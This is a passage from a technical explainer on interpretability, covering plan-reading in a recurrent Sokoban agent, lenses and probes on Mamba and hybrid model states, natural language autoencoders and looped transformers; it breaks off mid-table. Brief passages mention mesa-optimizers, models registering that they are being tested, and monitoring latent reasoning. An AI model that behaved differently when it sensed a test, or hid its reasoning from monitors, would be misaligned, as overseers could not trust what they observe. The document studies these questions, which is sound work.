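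The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this pacing gives the network time to complete its plan. Most circles began within the first five moves, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 of 0.51 compared with 0.68 at the same point in other games, and it then improved about 60% faster. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for 30 or more moves in at least 60% of levels. These results suggest that most circles are not accidental, although some may be.

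A network can represent a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a non-recurrent network on the same game and decoded its box pushes with an F1 of 0.85. But it computed its plan from scratch at every move, and the plan did not improve over the first moves of a game. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers, while non-recurrent ones continued to benefit from more. This may be because a recurrent agent can spread its planning over several moves.

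### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They then edited the memory cells at chosen squares by adding the probe's weight vector $w_k$ for the answer they wanted:

$$c_{x,y} \leftarrow c_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested edits to the agent's own route on 200 levels and edits to a box's route on 200, then repeated the tests with random vectors of similar size.

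| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors also made the agent take the long route surprisingly often, so some of the successes may come from simply disturbing the network. But the probe vectors did much better in every layer. In the published examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests that the edit changed the plan and not just the next move.

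Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They edited the state at a single square in standard hard levels, making the smallest change that raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value $\alpha$. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for that direction, the change is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

where $h$ here includes the memory cells. Boxes moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, the figure rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own moves, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

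The two studies got such different results for the agent's moves partly because Bush and colleagues edited many squares and repeated the edits at every move. After a single edit, the rest of the map still represents the old plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad route, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. An edit to a plan is less permanent than an edit to the hand-built counter because the network keeps recomputing the plan from the board.

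### The mechanism in the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the 2024 network's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of $h$ by eye and identified 59 "path channels" that hold the plan. In a box-right channel, for example, strong activity at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

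The researchers tested these labels by erasing what the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action in the intended way 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent channels, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

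Since single channels have readable meanings, the kernels between them are readable too. In a simplified form that leaves out the gates and most other channels, the activity $r_x$ of the box-right channel at square $x$ of a corridor changes as follows:

$$r_x \leftarrow \phi\,(r_x + a\,r_{x-1} + b\,r_{x+1} + s_x)$$

The positive weight $a$ extends a route forwards, $b$ extends it backwards, $s_x$ is the contribution from the board, and $\phi$ keeps the result within bounds. Suppose a box is on square 2 and its target is square 6, so the agent must push right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The board first activates squares 2 and 5. At the next application, $a$ activates square 3 and $b$ activates square 4, so the two ends meet. Negative contributions at squares 1 and 6 keep the activity from spreading past the box and the target.

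The same weights remove routes that fail. If square 4 is a wall, its activity becomes negative, and $b$ carries the negative value back along the route until the route disappears. Other kernels carry activity from one direction's channel to another's, so routes can turn corners. These kernels are weaker, so the network extends a route straight ahead when it can. The short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another at each square, so only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed the kernels responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

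Unlike a list of labelled channels, this account makes predictions. If negative activity at walls removes bad routes, making it positive should preserve them. When the researchers did this in one large level, the decoded plan went straight through a wall. Across transitions from 512 levels, the same change kept a route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term channels, where negative activity also has other functions.

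Another prediction is that the network won't favor the shorter of two routes when both are equally close to completion. It usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, but the mechanism has no measure of length. To test this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes already in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

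This account also led to a fix for boards larger than those in training, where the activity faded along long routes. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 raised the largest zig-zag level the network could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25, although larger factors could make the activity chaotic. Four more networks trained from other random seeds also had path channels and similar kernels.

It is less clear whether this is a search. Bush and colleagues say that it strongly resembles one that runs from both ends at once. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because it found no sign of a value attached to each competing plan. The later weight analysis suggests that the strength of a route's activity could be this value, since it decides whether the route survives. The 2025 paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that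 pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The network does compare routes, but the experiment with the two unfinished routes shows that activity strength is at best a rough substitute for reward.

The explanation is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and push another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

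### Why this plan was readable

The grid layout made the plan much easier to decode. The same kernels apply at every square, so a channel means the same thing across the board, and researchers can lay it over the level. Separate gates may also have favoured readable channels, as with the sentiment unit. In the 2024 study, each interpretable feature that sparse autoencoders found was already represented about as well or better by a single channel.

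The rules of the game also helped, because the researchers could tell from them what a plan had to contain. Each finished game supplied the right labels, and a tiny probe was enough because it only had to choose between four directions and "never". The network was small enough, at 1.29 million parameters, for people to check every channel by hand. But Bush and colleagues warn that their method of reading one square at a time is unlikely to work for networks without a spatial layout.

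Large language models lack most of these advantages. Their residual streams aren't laid out like a game board, their possible plans can't be described with a short list of concepts, and they have too many components for anyone to inspect by eye. Probing and then editing is easier to carry over. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the decoding step to a language model that navigates a grid. Its decoder predicts all the actions at once, because a decoder that predicted them one at a time could use its earlier predictions to work out a plan that the model never had.

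The evidence for ordinary text is more mixed. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models encode alternatives to the answer they give, to a degree that depends on the task and the model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes and interventions to look for planning sites, places in the text where a model's internal activity shapes later words, in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Whether these sites formed depended on the model's architecture and size, and the presence of information about future words suitable for planning was not enough for one to form.

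## Reading the memory of recurrent language models

A recurrent language model has no game board over which researchers could lay a channel, but its memory has a simple mathematical form. In Mamba and other state-space models, each recurrent layer updates its state $s$ and reads from it as follows:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ sets how much the old content decays, $B_t$ sets what the layer writes, and $C_t$ sets what it reads. Mamba computes all three from the current token's vector, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state.

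The state is large. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studies a Mamba-2 model with 8 billion parameters. Each layer runs 128 copies of the recurrence in parallel, each with a state of 64 × 128 numbers. One layer's state therefore has 1,048,576 numbers, 256 times as many as the residual stream has for one token.

### A sum of values and keys

If nothing decays, the state is a running sum of pairs. Each token writes a value $v_t$, which comes from $x_t$, under a key $k_t$, which comes from $B_t$:

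$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

This is the outer product that Young's atoms imitate, with rows and columns exchanged. A later token reads the state with a query $q$, which comes from $C_t$:

$$S_t\,q = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

A query returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the inner product of its key with the query. If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to one key returns only that key's value.

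Keys that are not perpendicular interfere. Take $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose inner product is 0.6, and store $v_1 = (1, 0)$ under the first and $v_2 = (0, 1)$ under the second. The state is

$$S = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S k_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$$

Reading the memory with the first key returns the first value plus 60% of the second. Storing (1, 0.6) under the key (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) under the key (0, 1) would produce the same matrix. So even someone who knows all four numbers in the matrix can't tell which key-value pairs were stored unless they also know the keys.

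Plain addition never revises what the memory already holds under a key. *KDA+* (2026) describes the remedy in several current designs, the delta rule, which first looks up what the memory returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The gate $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta_t = 1$, storing the second pair now makes $k_2$ return exactly $v_2$. But $k_1$ returns $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, so the correction keeps the newest item accurate but distorts the older one. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole state by one factor before each correction, and Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each entry of the key. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls erasing and writing separately. With a state of the same size, this raised a purely recurrent model's average accuracy on a set of language tests from 52.07%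 to 53.11%.

### Recall by hashing

A model with a small state can't give each of thousands of tokens a key perpendicular to all the others, but nearly perpendicular keys may be good enough. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* that Mamba learns to use such keys. They used a synthetic task in which the model reads pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and must answer 3 when B comes up again. The circuit they propose has four steps.

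1. A short convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, puts the previous token and the current one into the same vector.
2. The layer writes this vector into the state under a key computed from the previous token. The entry for 3 therefore has B's key.
3. When B appears again, the layer computes a query from it that matches B's key, and the state returns mostly the entry for 3.
4. The output matrix turns this entry into a score for each token.

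The key is a kind of hash, a short code that stands for a longer item. Because the codes are not exactly perpendicular, every other stored pair adds a small error to the answer. These errors usually have different signs and partly cancel, so with $N_f$ pairs their total grows like $\sqrt{N_f}$ instead of $N_f$. For a key of length $N$, token vectors of length $D$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, reliable recall then requires

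$$N D \;\propto\; N_f \log V$$

Doubling the number of pairs doubles the required state size, and so does squaring the vocabulary. Koren and colleagues also prove that no memory can do better than this rate. The accuracy of trained models of many sizes followed their predicted curve, although they had to adjust a constant to fit the full Mamba design.

The circuit also suggests how to read the state. Koren and colleagues multiplied the state on one side by the model's map from tokens to queries and on the other by its map from values to output scores. The result was a table with a column for each possible key and a row for each possible value. The raw state had no visible pattern, but the table closely matched the pairs in the prompt, so for this model the weights supply the missing information about the keys.

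A pretrained language model is harder to read this way. It has dozens of layers, and the middle layers seldom write a single token from the prompt, so researchers need a way to translate any layer's internal vectors into words.

### Three lenses

A lens does this with the model's own output matrix, $W_U$. Here $r_\ell$ is again the residual stream vector after layer $\ell$, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before $W_U$. Three common lenses differ only in what they do to $r_\ell$ first:

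$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{logit lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(r_\ell)\big)\\
\text{tuned lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell r_\ell + b_\ell)\big)\\
\text{Jacobian lens:}\quad & \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell r_\ell)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The logit lens treats a middle layer's vector as if it were already the final one. For the tuned lens, researchers train a matrix $M_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix is an average of derivatives:

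$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial r_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial r_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

It describes how a small change at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

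The difference matters when layers represent the same concept in different directions. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), the output matrix reads it along (0, 1), and the later layers on average map the first direction to the second. The logit lens gives "spider" a score of zero, while the Jacobian lens applies the average map first and gives it a score of one. The two lenses largely agree in the last few layers because the remaining layers change these directions little.

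Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to ordinary transformers, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the readings for "spider" and "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer for the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The tuned lens was less useful on such prompts because it tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

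The researchers also tested whether the lens finds the part of the vector that affects the answer. They built a separate vector for each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the lens readings fixed.

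The lens still misses much of what a model does. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French but kept writing fluent Spanish. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and the basic lens has no entry for concepts that take more than one token to write.

### Explanations in sentences

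Another Anthropic method is not limited to single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model as a pair. The verbalizer receives one residual stream vector in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor predicts the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for low reconstruction error, so the text has to carry information about the vector.

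The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the vectors' variance. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt the vector and added the difference to the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, about half of the couplets no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

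A text can have a low reconstruction error without being true, and some texts contain false claims. For example, a text about a passage on a royal dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme was usually right even when such details were wrong, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection to reports that a model believes it is being tested. These reports become rarer when researchers make a test more realistic, but the same would happen if the vector recorded only that the prompt looked artificial.

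No published work appears to have tried this method on a recurrent state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read residual streams, and so does *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the transformer Qwen3-8B. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), most related methods also read residual streams. One obstacle is size, because the verbalizer accepts a vector the same length as a token's, and a state 256 times larger would first need to be compressed or split.

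### The Jacobian lens on Mamba's state

The Jacobian lens is easier to extend, because a derivative with respect to the state is as well defined as one with respect to the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted a lens to both in each layer. The state lens is

$$J^{s}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

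where $Z$ is the sum of the final residual stream vectors over the prompt. A change to the state can reach $Z$ through the current token's output or through the states at later tokens, and the lens counts both routes. Nobody trains it on labelled concepts, so unlike a probe it can't memorise the answers.

They tested Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion and two versions of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion. For comparison they used the transformer Pythia-2.8B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. The 551 prompts came from six task families, and each prompt had at least one known intermediate concept. One multihop prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". Its intermediate concept was "Seattle".

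For each concept, Wang and Reid took the best rank it reached in any layer and turned the ranks into a score from 0 to 1. A lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1, one whose best rank is always tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never ranks it in the top 100 scores 0. The table gives the scores for Mamba-2.

| Task family | Residual stream, logit lens | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | State, Jacobian lens | State with its entries permuted | Residual stream and state combined |
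|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 | 0.714 |

The state lens scored higher than the residual Jacobian lens on all six families. A permuted control puts the state's entries in a fixed wrong order before applying the lens. This keeps the same numbers and gives the same 63 layers in which the lens could succeed by chance, but the control scored far lower on most tasks. The readable words therefore depend on the position of each number in the state.

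On order of operations, the state lens scored 0.795 and the Jacobian lens 0.460, but this gap exaggerates the state's advantage because the Jacobian lens reads Mamba-2's residual stream poorly on that task. The logit lens scored 0.647 on the same task and a tuned lens 0.666. The state lens still beat both on every family. Poetry was almost unreadable, with a score of 0.101 compared with 0.049 for the permuted state.

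Combining the two readouts gave the best score on five families. Some of that gain may not come from the state's content, because adding a permuted state to the residual readout also raised the score on four families. On order of operations, one of the four, the permuted state raised the score from 0.460 to 0.515, while the true state raised it to 0.807.

Results for the other models were similar but less uniform. The better of two versions of the state lens beat the residual Jacobian lens on five families for Mamba-1, five for one version of Mamba-3, and four for the other.

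The state also kept some concepts readable for longer than the residual stream did. In the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" ranked first in the state of Mamba-2's layer 28 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, but it wasn't in the residual stream's top 100 in any layer while the model read "its northern border". A question about the month whose birthstone is emerald gave the opposite result. "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end and never entered the state's top 100, although the model answered correctly.

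Word lists give a less selective measure. As the models read the last quarter of an 80-word list, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared in the lens's top five in at least one layer of Mamba-1's state, compared with 6.7 for Mamba-2's state and 2.1 for Pythia's residual stream. The count is a lower limit on what the state holds, and it depends heavily on how many layers the lens covers. For Mamba-1, it was 0.3 when the lens covered only some of the layers.

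### What the edits changed

Wang and Reid also edited the states to test whether the models use these concepts. For the simplest test, they let the model name a member of a category, such as a country, and tried to replace its choice. Exchanging the readings of the old and new concepts, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, often failed. An exchange pushes the wrong way wherever the new concept's reading is already the higher one. Wang and Reid's alternative always pushes towards the new concept. If $a$ and $b$ are the lens directions of the old and new concepts, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

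$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

An edit succeeded in this test if the new concept entered the model's top five predictions for the next token. Two-step questions were harder, because the model had to give the answer that followed from the new concept. The edits in the table changed the residual stream and the state together, except in Pythia, which has only a residual stream.

| Model | New concept in top five, exchange | New concept in top five, guarded push | Two-step answer changed as intended, exchange | Two-step questions answered correctly without edits |
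|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 61% | 75% | 6% | 21% |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 7% | 22% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 8% | 28% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 7% | 30% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 21% | 100% | 17% | 54% |

Editing the state alone also worked for naming. In Mamba-2, the guarded push put the new concept in the top five in 258 of 335 trials, while the reversed push never did. This shows that the state's lens directions can affect what the model outputs.

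There is much less evidence that the models reason with what the lens finds. After a push from "Einstein" to "Newton", a question about the person's first name should lead to "Isaac", but the models often output "Newton", the new concept itself. On Mamba-3, pushing only the state gave the intended answer to 16 of 90 two-step questions, and pushing the state and the residual stream together gave none. An older version of the edit did slightly better, with 19 of 90 compared with 1 of 90 for random directions. The effect is real, but the success rate is far below the 54 to 70% in the Claude models.

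Part of the difference is probably due to ability, since Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit. But another test suggests that Mamba-2 may not need the readable content of its state. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most active lens directions from the state at each position, throughout the middle half of the network. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The same removal in the residual stream left 22 of the 37 correct. The state could hold other copies of the removed content that the lens doesn't detect, or the residual stream could supply what the state lost.

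### A probe that found nothing

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, May 2026) seems to contradict these readouts. Wagh and Singh ran sentences through Mamba-130M, took the raw state after the last token and trained a small network on it to classify each sentence as grammatically acceptable or not. The network classified all 1,043 test sentences as acceptable, including the 322 that weren't. It scored 0.000 in all three runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

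They attribute the failure to the states being nearly identical. The states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. But small differences can still carry information. The vectors (100, 0.1) and (100, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999998, and the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. A probe on the same raw state told favourable from unfavourable film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, so the chance result for grammatical acceptability doesn't hold for the state in general.

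Wagh and Singh also shortened the state before probing it, by averaging over the 16 numbers along which the keys differ. This is equivalent to reading the memory with the same query, whatever it holds. In the example with two pairs, averaging the columns returns $0.5\,v_1 + 0.7\,v_2$, and a value stored under the key (0.71, −0.71) would contribute nothing to the average. Wang and Reid's lens uses every entry of the state and weights each by its effect on the output.

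The two studies also tested for different information, in models of very different sizes. A state can contain the word "Seattle" without indicating whether a sentence is grammatical. Mamba-130M did poorly on acceptability even when the probe used its layer outputs instead of its state. Averaged over the sentence, those outputs scored 0.253, compared with 0.475 for RoBERTa, a transformer of about the same size.

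Yarden and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they trained linear probes on the complete state of their 8-billion-parameter model. The probes could recover a person's profession, one of 20, from a list the model had read earlier. Their accuracy depended on whether the model had stored the right entry.

### Why retrieval fails

Mamba is worse than transformers at finding a specific item in a long text. The usual explanation is that its fixed-size state runs out of room. Yarden and colleagues tested this by naming the person to look up before showing the model a phone book. The model then needs to store only one number, so capacity should not be a problem, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books.

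The cause lies in how Mamba decides what to write. Each token has a gate $\Delta_t$, which controls forgetting and writing together:

$$A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad B_t = \Delta_t \tilde{B}_t$$

Here $A$ is a negative constant and $\tilde{B}_t$ is the write vector before gating. With $A = -1$, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes almost nothing, while a gate of 3 keeps 5% and writes strongly. The gate has to be large for the right phone number and close to zero for the others. Since the gate depends only on the current token's vector, that vector must already indicate whether the entry is the right one.

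When the word "target" was present, a linear probe could tell the right entry from the others within one or two layers. Without it, the probe took nearly ten layers to reach its full accuracy, and the gates reflected the difference between entries only several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that matter most for retrieval had already written their states.

Interventions confirmed that the gates affect accuracy. Yarden and colleagues ran the model on both versions of a prompt and copied the gate values for the ten digits of the phone number from the marked version to the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the marked level, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the unmarked level. Increasing the gate values for those digits brought accuracy close to 100%, but this required knowing in advance which digits to choose.

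Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, attribute the problem to a bottleneck instead. They multiplied selected activity in several state-space models by 5 or 2 and report an average improvement of 8.27% on six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M, however, their method selected 668 of 768 candidate components. Amplifying most of a layer may well improve performance, but that improvement would be weak evidence for a narrow bottleneck.

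### What the state does in hybrid models

Many developers avoid the retrieval problem by mixing recurrent layers with a few attention layers, which can look up earlier tokens exactly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0-H, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear among the released hybrids. Granite 4.0-H uses attention in a smaller share of its layers than Qwen3.5 does, with four attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra are hybrids too, and Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side in every block.

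Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the recurrent state and the attention cache separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let the model read a text, erased one of the two memories, and then asked a question. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items from a dictionary or list. With only the recurrent state, they got none right. The pattern reversed for an instruction to answer in a particular language, which the models followed 70 to 80% as often as usual with only the state and about 1% of the time with only the cache.

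Erasing half of a memory puts a model in an abnormal condition, so the researchers also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the dictionary value from the first text, in the language requested in the second.

Models with only the state made errors that resemble human false memories. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they tended to report that "sleep" had been on it. They also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", but seldom accepted a compound when only one of its parts had appeared. The state seems to preserve meanings and parts of words but lose which parts belonged together, as expected of a memory whose items overlap.

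A recurrent state that can't retrieve an item may still determine which item the attention layers retrieve. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Three recurrent layers just before an attention layer prepared that layer's query. When they replaced the three layers' output at the last token with the output from a prompt about another key, the model gave the other key's value in 97 to 99% of cases. Transplanting the recurrent state itself also redirected the answer.

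Removing the output of these three layers did not lower accuracy on the main version of the task, because later layers made up for the loss. In the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding layers cut accuracy to 13%.

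## Reading looped transformers

A looped transformer carries its state from one pass through a block of layers to the next, whereas Mamba carries its state from token to token. The looped transformer's state is an ordinary residual stream, so researchers can apply the usual probes and lenses to it. But a lens that works after one pass may fail after the next, and a pattern it shows may be an artifact of the lens.

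### How the loop receives the prompt

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* divides these models into two groups. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, as the starting state. In a re-read loop, a few opening layers called the prelude turn the prompt into vectors $e$, which the block receives again at every pass, while the state itself starts as random numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
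\text{carry loop:}\quad & h_0 = \text{prompt}, & h_{t+1} &= f(h_t)\\
\text{re-read loop:}\quad & h_0 = \text{random}, & h_{t+1} &= f(h_t,\ e)
\end{aligned}
$$

| Model | Loop | Layers in the block | Layers that run once | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 24 | none | 4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 48 | none | 4 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 25 | 3 | up to 20 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 16 | random, 8 on average |
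| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 8 | random, 16 on average |
| Huginn (3.5B) | re-read | 4 | 4 | random, 32 on average |

Suppose a re-read loop has a one-number state and updates it by $h \leftarrow 0.5h + e$, where $e = 1$ encodes the prompt. Starting from 8, the state goes to 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and starting from −4, it goes to −1, 0.5 and 1.25. Both sequences approach 2, which is $2e$, so the result depends on the prompt and not on the starting state. In a carry loop, the prompt enters only as the starting state, and the update $h \leftarrow 0.5h$ would gradually erase it. A carry loop therefore has to preserve differences between starting states, including any caused by errors.

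### Training the last pass or every pass

Training can apply the model's output layer to the state after the last pass only, or to the state after each of the $K$ passes. If $\mathrm{CE}(h_k)$ is the prediction error after pass $k$, the two quantities to minimise are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{last}} = \mathrm{CE}(h_K), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{every}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{CE}(h_k)$$

A looped transformer can be trained on its final output alone or on its output after every pass. Training on the final output alone does not require earlier states to take a form that the output layer can decode. Ouro's training uses a weighted version of the second method. Huginn's uses only the final output, but because the number of passes varies at random, its output layers are still trained to decode states from many depths.

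Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, compared the two methods on small models with four passes. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. With last-pass training, a model with 129 million parameters had a perplexity of 250 after the first pass and 4.66 after the fourth. With every-pass training, the figures were 4.98 and 4.97. Every-pass training made the first state readable, but the later passes barely improved the prediction.

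Sharma and Vu trace this to growth in the length of the state vector. Length doesn't affect the prediction because the output layer first rescales each vector to a standard length, so (3, 4) and (300, 400) give the same result. But the block adds its updates to the unscaled vector. Adding (4, −3) turns the first vector by 45 degrees and the second by about half a degree. In the every-pass model, the average length grew to 56,051, and later passes could hardly turn the state. With a penalty on length, the average length was 22, and perplexity fell from 4.67 after the first pass to 4.53 after the fourth. Ouro avoids the problem by rescaling the state between passes. In models that don't, a lens that rescales the state before decoding it will not show changes in length.

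The training method also determines when a stored fact becomes readable. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people. They scored each readout by how many bits better it was than a uniform guess among the possible answers. With 200 possible birth cities, a perfect readout of the city would score 7.64 bits. A negative score means the readout did worse than guessing.

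Eight-pass models trained on the last pass needed about 3.9 passes to reach 95% of their final score for 20,000 people and 6.7 passes for 100,000. This looks like a search that takes longer when the memory is fuller. But Massoli and colleagues also trained eight matched pairs of models, one model on the last pass and the other on every pass, with a separate rescaling step for each pass.

| Readout after the first pass | Trained on the last pass | Trained on every pass |
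|---|---|---|
| Model's own output layer | −94.1 to −1.2 bits | 8.89 to 8.90 bits |
| Tuned lens | −0.6 to 5.3 bits | 8.92 to 8.93 bits |

Both kinds of model ended with almost the same score, so the task does not require the delay. The left column also shows that the same state can look far worse than useless with one readout and partly informative with another.

### Two readings of one Huginn state

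The first detailed attempt to read Huginn encountered this problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the model sums with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to answer immediately without written working. They ran 16 passes and decoded the state after every layer in two ways. One was the logit lens, which applies the output matrix $W_U$ directly. The other, the coda lens, first runs the state $s$ through the coda $C$, the two closing layers that Huginn normally applies after its last pass:

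$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s))\big)$$

The table shows the five top-ranked words for two states.

| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
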